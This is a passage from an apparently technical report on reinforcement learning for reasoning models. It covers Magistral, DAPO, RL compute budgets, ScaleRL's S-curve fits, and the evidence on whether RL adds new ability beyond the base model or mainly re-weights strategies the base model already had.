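Published RL budgets range from less than 0.01% of pretraining compute, for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, to roughly as much as pretraining, for xAI's Grok 4. This share does not reliably predict how much a model gained on AIME, because some developers started from another model's solutions and some had better training methods. When the model, data and method stay the same, the score tends to follow an S-curve as RL compute increases, and most of the gain comes early.

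### Magistral Medium

The French company Mistral provides the closest parallel to the step from V3 to R1. *Magistral* (2025) describes how it trained a finished chat model, Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, further with RL alone. AIME 2024 pass@1 rose from 26.8% to 73.6%, or from about 8 of the 30 problems to about 22. Mistral calls this a gain of nearly 50%, meaning percentage points.

| Test | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium |
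|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 26.8% | 73.6% |
| AIME 2024, cons@64 | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 21.2% | 64.9% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| GPQA | 59.6% | 70.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (v5) | 29.1% | 59.4% |

Mistral says it used no solutions from other reasoning models in this run. DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on solutions from an early version of R1, so Magistral's 47-point gain probably measures what RL adds to a chat model better than the 41-point gap between V3 and R1. Mistral's statement covers only the RL run, though, and Mistral Medium 3's own training could have included some reasoning data.

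Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems and removed those that were incomplete or hard to check, which left 501,000. To judge difficulty, it had an older model attempt each problem 16 times and dropped the ones that the model solved very often or never. Because a weak model fails on many good problems, Mistral then used the surviving set to train a stronger 24-billion-parameter model and had that model reassess the difficulty of the whole original collection. It also dropped problems where most of the model's answers agreed with each other but not with the answer key, since the key was then probably wrong. This left 38,000 mathematics problems, and Mistral added 35,000 programming problems.

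A correct answer in the right format earned a reward of 1.0, and a wrong one in the right format earned 0.1. A response entirely in the user's language gained another 0.1, and one close to the length limit lost up to 0.1. Mistral used GRPO but removed the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, because it found that the model drifted far even with the penalty and that keeping the copy didn't justify the compute.

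To keep solutions getting longer as the model improved, Mistral gave it harder problems and twice raised the length it could write without penalty, from about 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000. Longer solutions take more memory, so Mistral also cut the batch size from about 8,000 solutions to 4,000 and then 2,000.

Mistral also avoided the idle time that probably slowed R1-Zero's training. Its chips for generating solutions run continuously. After each update, they receive the new parameters in under five seconds and use them to continue half-written solutions. Several successive versions of the model may therefore write parts of the same solution, but Mistral found that this did no harm as long as the number of solutions in progress wasn't much larger than the batch.

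None of this is enough to calculate a training budget, which would require either the number of steps and the average solution length or a count of GPU-hours.

Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% on AIME at the start and 62.5% after RL on mathematics alone. RL on programming alone raised the score to 49.7%, more than half of that gain. Mistral also tried imitation at this size by fine-tuning the model on Magistral Medium's solutions. This gave 65.4%, compared with 65.8% for RL alone and 70.7% for fine-tuning followed by RL. Mistral thus found no AIME gap between RL alone and imitation, whereas DeepSeek had observed that smaller models do worse with RL alone.

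To study the effect of length, Mistral took the checkpoints from this model's RL run and found the two directions in which the parameters had changed most. It then shifted the final model's parameters along those directions by varying amounts and had each altered model write 8,192 solutions. Along one direction, length and reward rose together, and for average lengths between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens the reward grew with the logarithm of the length. Mistral concludes that the improvement comes mainly from longer solutions. However, the altered models differ in their parameters as well as in the length of their solutions, so the experiment can't separate the two effects any better than comparing V3 with R1 can.

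### DAPO

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce a DeepSeek result. DeepSeek had reached 47% on AIME 2024 by applying RL to Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba. With standard GRPO on the same model, the team got only 30%, and it suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. It then made a series of changes, which it calls DAPO, and reached 50%.

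| Method, with each change added to the ones above | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore solutions that hit the length limit | 36% |
| Loosen the upper clip | 38% |
| Penalize solutions gradually as they near the limit | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Replace questions that the model always or never solves | 50% |

Two of the changes deal with long solutions. The team first excluded solutions that hit the length limit from the training update, so that sound but unfinished reasoning no longer counted as wrong. It then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to 1 point at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer normally earns 1 point, but one that takes 18,432 tokens, halfway through that range, earns 0.5.

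The team raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28 so that unlikely tokens could gain more probability in each update. Under the 0.2 limit, an update gains nothing from raising a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2%, whereas a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Training under that limit therefore made the most likely continuations more certain and left little room for others, until all the model's attempts at a question looked nearly the same.

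Standard GRPO also gives each solution equal weight, so a token in a 10,000-token solution counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token solution. Weighting all tokens equally instead lets the model learn more from good long solutions and discourages rambling ones. The change added only one point, but the team says it made training more stable.

The last change added the most, eight points. Questions that the model always solved gave no training signal, and their share grew throughout training, so the team kept sampling new questions until each batch was full of useful ones. The team tested the changes in only one order, so the gain might have been smaller if this change had come first.

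*DAPO* gives no GPU-hours, but a rough estimate is possible. Each round produced 16 solutions to each of 512 questions, and the team split these 8,192 solutions into 16 updates, just as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. It says it needed half as many steps as DeepSeek, whose run on this model took more than 10,000, so it made about 5,000 updates on about 2.6 million solutions. If these averaged 4,000 tokens (an assumption), the RL took

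$$(2.6 \times 10^{6}) \times 4{,}000 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times 8 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP},$$

plus the cost of generating the solutions that the team threw away. That is about a fifth of R1-Zero's RL. The training set had only 17,000 questions, so the model would have seen each one about nine times.

The score started near zero, and some of the 50-point rise may come from learning to present answers properly or from recalling problems, since the pretraining data for Qwen's base models may have included the exam. Neither can easily explain the 20-point gap between standard GRPO and DAPO, because both runs started from the same base model. That gap came mainly from the method and did not require scaling up the training.

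### Published budgets

The smallest documented RL stage belongs to Phi-4-reasoning-plus. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft drew 64 problems at a time from a pool of 72,401, and training on only about 6,400 was enough to raise accuracy significantly in mathematics and other reasoning. Epoch AI estimates the compute from 90 steps, 8 solutions per problem and an average of 10,000 tokens, which it read off a graph:

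$$90 \times 64 \times 8 \times 10{,}000 \approx 460 \text{ million tokens}.$$

For a model with 14 billion parameters, this is about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or $5 \times 10^{19}$ at 8. R1-Zero generated roughly 90 times as many tokens.

Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra is at the high end of the early models in absolute RL compute. Its RL took 140,000 H100-hours, compared with 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation and estimates about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 0.4% of the $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP that Meta used to pretrain the original model, Llama 3.1 405B. R1-Zero's chips ran at only 2% to 5% utilisation. At 5%, Llama-Nemotron's RL would come to about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 0.06% of the pretraining compute.

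The Chinese company MiniMax trained its first large reasoning model for longer than either R1-Zero or R1 was trained. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the full RL run finished within three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, at a rental cost of about $0.53 million. Three weeks on that many GPUs is 258,000 GPU-hours, about 1.8 times the total for R1-Zero and R1.

Two later models used much more RL compute relative to pretraining. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 puts post-training compute at more than 10% of pretraining compute, though this covers all post-training and not only RL. xAI's chart for Grok 4 shows RL compute near the scale of pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) compares the increase in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 with the roughly tenfold increase from o1 to o3. There seems to be no public estimate of RL compute for the leading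 closed models of 2026.

| Model | RL budget | Share of pretraining | Unit of the share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP | under 0.01% | FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours | under 1% | FLOP | Nvidia's hours, Epoch AI's estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 H800-hours | 3.8% (0.4% in FLOP) | GPU-hours | DeepSeek |
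| MiniMax-M1 | about 258,000 H800-hours | unknown | – | MiniMax |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | all post-training | over 10% | cost | DeepSeek |
| Grok 4 | not stated | near 100% | "compute", not defined further | xAI's chart |

The shares for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Llama-Nemotron Ultra understate the training behind their scores. Before any RL, Microsoft fine-tuned its model on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia fine-tuned its model on solutions from R1. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned model already came close to R1 on AIME. RL mattered more on GPQA Diamond, where it raised the score from 66.4% to 76.0%, past R1's 71.5%. Most of the Nvidia model's AIME gain therefore came from imitating R1, which DeepSeek had already trained with RL. Epoch AI likewise concludes that a good benchmark score reveals little about how much RL a model has had.

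Grok 4's share is also hard to compare with the others, because xAI's chart may show GPU-hours rather than FLOP. R1-Zero's share was ten times larger in GPU-hours than in FLOP. If xAI's chart does show GPU-hours and its RL was as inefficient as DeepSeek's, RL equal to pretraining on the chart would be only about a tenth of pretraining in FLOP.

### How the ScaleRL study measured returns to RL

A report on one finished model can't show how it would have performed with twice the training compute. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, tested the effect of additional RL compute directly. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mainly to train a model with 8 billion parameters, and varied both the method and the amount of RL. They call the best method they found ScaleRL.

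They first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, after removing material that overlapped with AIME 2024 and 2025. They then took about 53,000 mathematics problems, held back 1,000 for testing, and used the rest for RL. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each held-back problem 16 times. The scores below are the average share of correct attempts on these problems, not AIME problems, though AIME 2024 results also rose steadily with compute.

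Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the results:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used for RL, in GPU-hours, and $R(C)$ is the score. The other symbols are constants:

- $R_0$ is the score before RL.
- $A$ is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never reaches.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
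- $B$ sets how steep the climb is.

This is the same S-curve that relates benchmark scores to pretraining compute, but with a floor and a ceiling that can take any value instead of 0 and 1. Suppose a model starts at 0.16, close to V3-Base's AIME score, and has a ceiling of 0.80:

| RL compute | Score if $B = 1$ | Score if $B = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.48 | 0.48 |
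| 2 × $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 10 × $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 100 × $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.79 | 0.80 |

With $B = 1$, the first tenfold increase in compute beyond $C_{\text{mid}}$ adds 26 points and the next adds 5. A method with a higher $B$ or a lower $C_{\text{mid}}$ reaches the ceiling sooner, but only a higher $A$ improves the final score.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero, but it used faster chips and trained a much smaller model. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the rest of the run closely followed the extrapolated curve. The curve's ceiling was 0.645, with $C_{\text{mid}}$ at about 10,900 hours and $B$ at 1.70. On this fit, the model had made 80% of the gain from its starting score to the ceiling after 25,000 hours, 93% after 50,000 and 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run therefore added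 at most three points, whatever the starting score was.

Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law rather than an S-curve. A power law fitted to the same first half of the run predicted an eventual score of 100%, but predicted 74% when the fit left out a few thousand more hours at the start. The S-curve predicted 64.5% in both cases.

The ceiling applies to a fixed model, problem set and method, so it is not a permanent limit of the model. In these runs, more compute meant more passes over the same 53,000 problems, and performance may have flattened partly because the model was running out of new things to learn from them. New or harder problems might raise the ceiling, but Khatri and colleagues leave the effect of the amount of training data to future work.

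### What raised the ceiling and what saved compute

Khatri and colleagues repeated the same run three times and estimated that a fitted ceiling is uncertain by about 0.02. Several choices moved the ceiling by more than that.

| Choice | Fitted ceiling | Compute needed for half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | 0.52 to 0.61 | – |
| Different loss function from DAPO's | much higher | – |
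| Limit on generation raised from 14,000 tokens to 32,000 | 0.61 to 0.645 | 4.4 times as much |
| Batch raised from 768 to 2,048 | 0.61 to 0.645 | 4.3 times as much |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.61 to 0.71 | 1.7 times as much |
| 8, 16, 24 or 32 solutions per question | 0.585 to 0.61 | up to 1.2 times as much |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | about the same | – |

Numerical precision matters because the chips that generate solutions and the chips that update the model run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities. Computing the last layer more precisely reduces the mismatch.

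The better loss function, CISPO, comes from MiniMax. In GRPO and DAPO, a token whose probability has moved past the clip no longer contributes to the update. CISPO caps the token's weight but still includes it in the update. *MiniMax-M1* reports that this trained Qwen2.5-32B twice as fast as DAPO. Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO also raised the performance ceiling and was much less sensitive to where the cap was set. With DAPO's loss, changing the upper clip changed the ceiling.

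Short experiments can mislead when testing a longer solution limit or a larger batch. Both changes slowed the model's improvement at first but eventually led to higher scores than the original settings. A team that compared the settings after a few thousand GPU-hours would have chosen the shorter limit and the smaller batch and ended up with a lower score.

The larger model had the highest ceiling, and it beat the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer with a good base model can therefore reach higher scores with less RL compute. This fits DeepSeek's early failure with RL on its smallest models.

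Letting the generating chips run continuously, as Mistral does, mostly saved compute, as did the choice of how to average the loss over solutions. However, Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about some of the choices. In their summary, they list the order of problems among the choices that hardly affect the ceiling, but dropping questions the model had already mastered raised the ceiling in their own test. They also say in one place that continuous generation leaves the ceiling about the same and in another that it is one of the few choices that shift it.

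Which choices raise the ceiling also depends on the starting point. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in the finished ScaleRL method, the ceiling always stayed within the margin of error, even when they went back to DAPO's loss or the less precise arithmetic. Undoing a choice mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. A choice can apparently help a weak method a lot but add little to a strong one, perhaps because several choices prevent the same instabilities. More precise arithmetic still helped on the larger model.

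In a direct comparison, ScaleRL also reached a higher ceiling than the methods of DeepSeek, DAPO, Magistral and MiniMax. The comparison is not entirely fair to DeepSeek, because Khatri and colleagues ran its method, GRPO, with a clip of 0.2, whereas DeepSeek used 10 for R1. Their GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more solutions hit the length limit. DeepSeek reported no such instability in its own run.

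### A straight line or an S-curve

OpenAI's charts show AIME scores rising in a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute. In April 2026, Meta reported similar log-linear gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model. A straight line has no ceiling, so extrapolating it gives much more optimistic forecasts than an S-curve does, but the two are hard to tell apart over a small range of compute.

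In the example with $B = 1$, a straight line tangent to the S-curve at $C_{\text{mid}}$ rises about 37 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At twice $C_{\text{mid}}$, the line gives 0.591 and the S-curve gives 0.587. At ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$, the line gives 0.85, which is above the ceiling, and at a hundred times it gives 1.22, which is impossible.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, tested both curves on real training runs in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained the base model Qwen3-14B with GRPO, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, where the two were often nearly indistinguishable, and then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute.

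The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run with programming began to level off, and the S-curve predicted its later scores better than the line did on AIME, MATH-500 and on average. In mathematics, the predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit. They were worse for programming and planning, where scores fluctuated more.

Cheng and colleagues faced a harder test than Khatri and colleagues because they predicted scores on separate benchmarks rather than on problems held back from the training set. Yu and colleagues had found in their work on DAPO that the final reward on training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on a separate test. Good predictions on the training distribution therefore don't guarantee good predictions for AIME.

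Cheng and colleagues also suggest why both curves fit. In their simplified model, RL mainly changes how often the network picks a strategy that works. Once the network can carry out those strategies reliably, its score depends on the probability of picking one. Either curve matches that probability with less than 1% error over changes of up to 30 percentage points. The argument supports only short extrapolations.

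The longest extrapolation in either study, on Llama 4 Scout, goes from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. That is a factor of 2.8, compared with a factor of ten from o1 to o3.

The fitted curves are also much steeper than OpenAI's line. On an S-curve, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes $81^{1/B}$ times the compute, or about ten times for the standard ScaleRL run, where $B = 1.92$. OpenAI's chart shows o1 and o3 rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Different tests and models may account for some of this difference. OpenAI may also have kept changing its problems and methods, and possibly its base model, as it added compute. Each change could have raised the ceiling just as the previous version was levelling off, so that a series of short S-curves looked like one long line. If so, a developer that added only compute would fall below the line.

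### Whether RL has caught up with pretraining

In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that RL compute would probably reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026. It assumed that RL compute would keep growing tenfold every three to five months, as it had from o1 to o3, while the largest runs grew about fourfold a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, and progress in reasoning might slow.

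The prediction started from Epoch AI's earlier estimate for R1, which was too high. The corrected estimate of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP delays the crossing considerably if the other assumptions stay the same. The table counts months from R1's release in January 2025 and puts the largest runs at $10^{26}$ FLOP on that date.

| RL compute grows tenfold every | With the old estimate | With the corrected estimate |
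|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 4 months | 11 months | 19 months |
| 5 months | 15 months | 26 months |

With the corrected figure, RL would catch up between about March 2026 and March 2027. It would catch up sooner if another company was already well ahead of DeepSeek in early 2025, as OpenAI may have been with o3.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the best evidence that the prediction came true. If its RL used about as much compute as its pretraining, xAI reached that level before 2026. The comparison relies on xAI's own chart, which has no stated unit.

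DeepSeek increased its RL compute more slowly. Recorded work on R1-Zero and R1 took 5.5% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining, and V3.2's post-training, reported in December 2025, used more than 10% as much compute as its pretraining. The two figures don't cover quite the same work, and "more than 10%" is only a lower bound. But if the true share was close to 10%, it only about doubled in a year, while Epoch AI's growth rate would have multiplied RL compute by at least 200 over the same period.

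Nobody outside the companies can say whether RL compute has overtaken pretraining compute for the closed models that now lead. The prediction that it would do so looks plausible for xAI and probably wrong for DeepSeek, and it remains untested for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

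## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws out what the base model had

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning (RL) used about 0.4% as many FLOP as pretraining, yet it raised the AIME score by 62 points. One explanation is that DeepSeek-V3-Base could already solve most of the problems in a small share of its attempts, and RL trained it to solve them reliably. Most of the ability would then come from pretraining, and further RL on the same base model would eventually stop improving it. If RL instead teaches methods that the base model lacked, a developer could keep improving one pretrained model for much longer.

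It is plausible that RL draws out ability the base model already had, because the model learns nothing about correctness from a group of rollouts unless at least one is right. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 28% of groups of 16 will contain a correct solution. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than 0.2% of groups will, though what the model learns on other problems may still help.

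### Testing the base model with many attempts

Researchers usually study this question with pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$ chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

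Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on an exam. After RL, it solves 60% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the other 40%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 46 | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |

The RL-trained model is far more useful to anyone who needs an answer, but the base model solves more of the problems from 46 attempts onward because it has some chance of solving each one. A model's coverage is the share of problems it solves within a large number of attempts.

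Coverage is less reliable on AIME than on most tests because each problem has only 1,000 possible answers. A program that guessed at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

### Where the base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each base model with a version that another team had trained by RL, such as the DAPO model, on six mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2024, they drew 1,024 solutions per problem from each model, each up to 16,384 tokens long.

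The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then pulled ahead on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

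The same pattern appeared in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but leaves it unable to solve some problems it could solve before.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
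|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the loss in coverage came after step 150, when the training score was still rising quickly but the test score was barely rising. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps is about 29 passes through the training set, compared with the 1.6 that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero. The later losses may therefore come partly from overtraining on a small set of problems.

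Imitating a stronger model had a different effect. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's solutions, and the resulting model stayed well ahead of its base at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that a teacher can give a student new reasoning patterns. The same may not apply to R1's own fine-tuning, since most of the solutions R1 imitated came from models that DeepSeek had trained from R1's own base.

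### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One of the base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct has two errors in its final calculation. The problem, from AIME 2024, asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the items it lists. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so it reaches the right answer, 73.

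To reduce the effect of lucky answers, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the model could occasionally guess without showing any working, which left 18. They then read every solution that reached the right answer on the hardest of these. The base model had answered seven correctly, and they found at least one sound solution for five of them and couldn't decide about another. The RL-trained model had answered six correctly, four of them with at least one sound solution. The check suggests that luck doesn't explain all of the base model's coverage, but it included very few problems. The solution with the cancelling errors also suggests that the marking may have been lenient.

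In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure than pass@K. It counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and correct reasoning. If a model gets the right answer in 2% of attempts, but both the right answer and correct reasoning in only 0.2%, its pass@100 is 87% and its CoT-Pass@100 is 18%.

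The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO model trained from it. The base model caught up by the ordinary measure, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the RL-trained model stayed ahead by the stricter one on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the base model's training. The gain was harder to see on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model already solved the problems properly within a few tries, and scores on Minerva did not improve.

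Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does, and $p_c$ the share of attempts with correct reasoning. In a large group of rollouts, the average GRPO advantage of an attempt with correct reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

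where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $p_c = 0.2$, correct reasoning earns an average advantage of about +1.46 and flawed reasoning about −0.36. RL therefore favours sound reasoning on average, even though some flawed solutions earn the full reward. In the team's own run of the DAPO method, many right answers to easy training questions still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

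The main weakness of this evidence is that a model judged the solutions. There were too many for people to check, so the team used an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from a later version of R1. It checked each solution several times, and the results held whether the team required one favourable verdict, a majority or a unanimous one. Repeated checks reduce random mistakes but not a consistent bias. A judge distilled from a reasoning model might rate solutions in that model's style more highly. The comparison also covers only one base model and its RL-trained version.

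### Longer training and tasks the base model rarely solves

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would take a model past its base. Nvidia's ProRL project tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. *Scaling Up RL*, by the project's team (Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes about 16,000 H100-hours of training on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. When progress stalled or scores fell, the team replaced the reference copy with the current model, as DeepSeek had done every 400 steps.

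Average pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning the required format. The starting model put its answers in a box when the puzzles called for different markers, so it failed even on simple arithmetic. The trained model made little progress on some of the harder puzzle types, and the team suspects this is because the starting model lacked the necessary skills or knowledge.

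*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares the ProRL model's coverage with that of its starting model. On one graph-colouring puzzle, pass@1 rose from 14% to 100%, but the starting model also reached 100% with 64 attempts. On a harder version, it needed 2,048 attempts. In both cases, training made success far more reliable, but the trained model solved nothing that the starting model couldn't solve with enough attempts. The evidence for new ability is stronger on another version, apparently with larger graphs, where pass@1 rose from 0.0% to 88.1%. Coverage shrank on some other tasks, and Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL team acknowledged such losses.

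Cheng and colleagues later found both effects in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B and an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then sampled 1,024 solutions to each test problem. One test was BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets.

| Test | Model | Pass@1, before and after RL | Pass@1024, before and after RL |
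|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 15.7% to 33.5% | 90.0% to 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12.0% to 24.0% | 76.7% to 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen | 73.0% to 87.1% | 97.8% to 96.6% |
| BoxNet | Qwen | 3.8% to 9.9% | 34.0% to 51.0% |
| AIME 2024 | Gemma | 24.4% to 27.8% | 80.0% to 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma | 18.1% to 20.5% | 66.7% to 60.0% |
| MATH-500 | Gemma | 81.3% to 82.7% | 94.8% to 94.4% |
| BoxNet | Gemma | 9.1% to 7.3% | 16.0% to 30.0% |

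After reinforcement learning, pass@1 rose in all six mathematics comparisons, and pass@1024 fell in five of them. On AIME 2024, Qwen's base model was still behind the trained model at 256 attempts and overtook it somewhere between 256 and 1,024.

The AIME changes are too small to be strong evidence. On the 2024 exam, Qwen dropped from 27 problems to 25 after RL. In 1,024 attempts, the base model had answered one of the two lost problems correctly three times and the other once. Guessing would produce about one correct answer in that many attempts, so these may not have been real solutions. On the 2025 exam, the RL-trained model gained two problems, one with 24 correct answers and the other with one. Cheng and colleagues calculate that changes this large would occur by chance about half the time on each exam.

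The BoxNet results are more convincing. Before RL, Gemma failed one of the puzzles in all 1,024 attempts, but afterwards it solved that puzzle 749 times. The base model's plan delivered only one of three boxes, while the plan after RL delivered all three and included a required intermediate move. Gemma's pass@1 on BoxNet still fell, because it lost more successes on puzzles it already solved than it gained on newly solved ones.

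Training can also remove a solution that the base model used often. Qwen's base model solved one programming problem 375 times in 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by first sorting the inputs. After RL on mathematics and code, every program the model wrote for that problem was too slow.

### RL as a change in the choice of strategy

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by treating a solution as two steps, in which the model picks a strategy and then carries it out. For a problem $x$, the probability of picking strategy $z$ and reaching answer $y$ is

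$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z).$$

RL makes strategies that work on the training problems more likely, and this preference carries over to other problems that look similar to the network. Let $S$ be the strategies that training favours on a new problem and $M$ the ones that would actually work on it. In the limiting case, the model uses only strategies in $S$ and keeps their relative frequencies from the base model. Its chance of picking one that works is then

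$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model's probability. Suppose the base model uses strategy A 70% of the time, B 28% and C 2%, and training favours B and C:

| The only strategy that works | Success before RL | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0% |
| B | 28% | 93% |
| C | 2% | 7% |

On the problem that needs C, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from 28% to 67%, so coverage improves even though the model has no new strategies. The chance falls to zero on the problem that needs A. Whether coverage rises or falls over a whole benchmark depends mostly on the problems that the model solves about once in $k$ attempts, because easier ones still get solved and much harder ones remain unsolved.

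To see whether real models behave like this, the team collected 16 solutions to each of 240 questions from Qwen's base model and 16 from a version trained with RL on mathematics. A language model sorted the solutions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 for the same question. For example, on one programming question the base model compared pairs of positions directly in all 16 answers, while the RL-trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16.

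The 12.7% doesn't show that RL added those strategies. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. The theory shows that re-weighting is enough to explain both gains and losses in coverage. It doesn't show that RL does nothing else, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies from the start.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without exploration from outside, ordinary RL can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model's distribution already contains.

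The line between re-weighting existing abilities and adding new ones is hard to draw for long solutions. Suppose a problem requires ten correct decisions in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each decision to 95%, the model will solve it about 60% of the time. The base model could already make each decision correctly, but it almost never got all ten right in the same attempt.

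### When a controlled experiment finds new ability

Researchers rarely know exactly what a commercial base model saw in pretraining, so they can't tell whether a solution is new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small, 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems. They controlled how many operations each problem required and what its story was about. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which also addresses the objection that a model can reach the right answer by luck.

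In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the base model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20. The team then trained the model with RL on problems of different difficulty.

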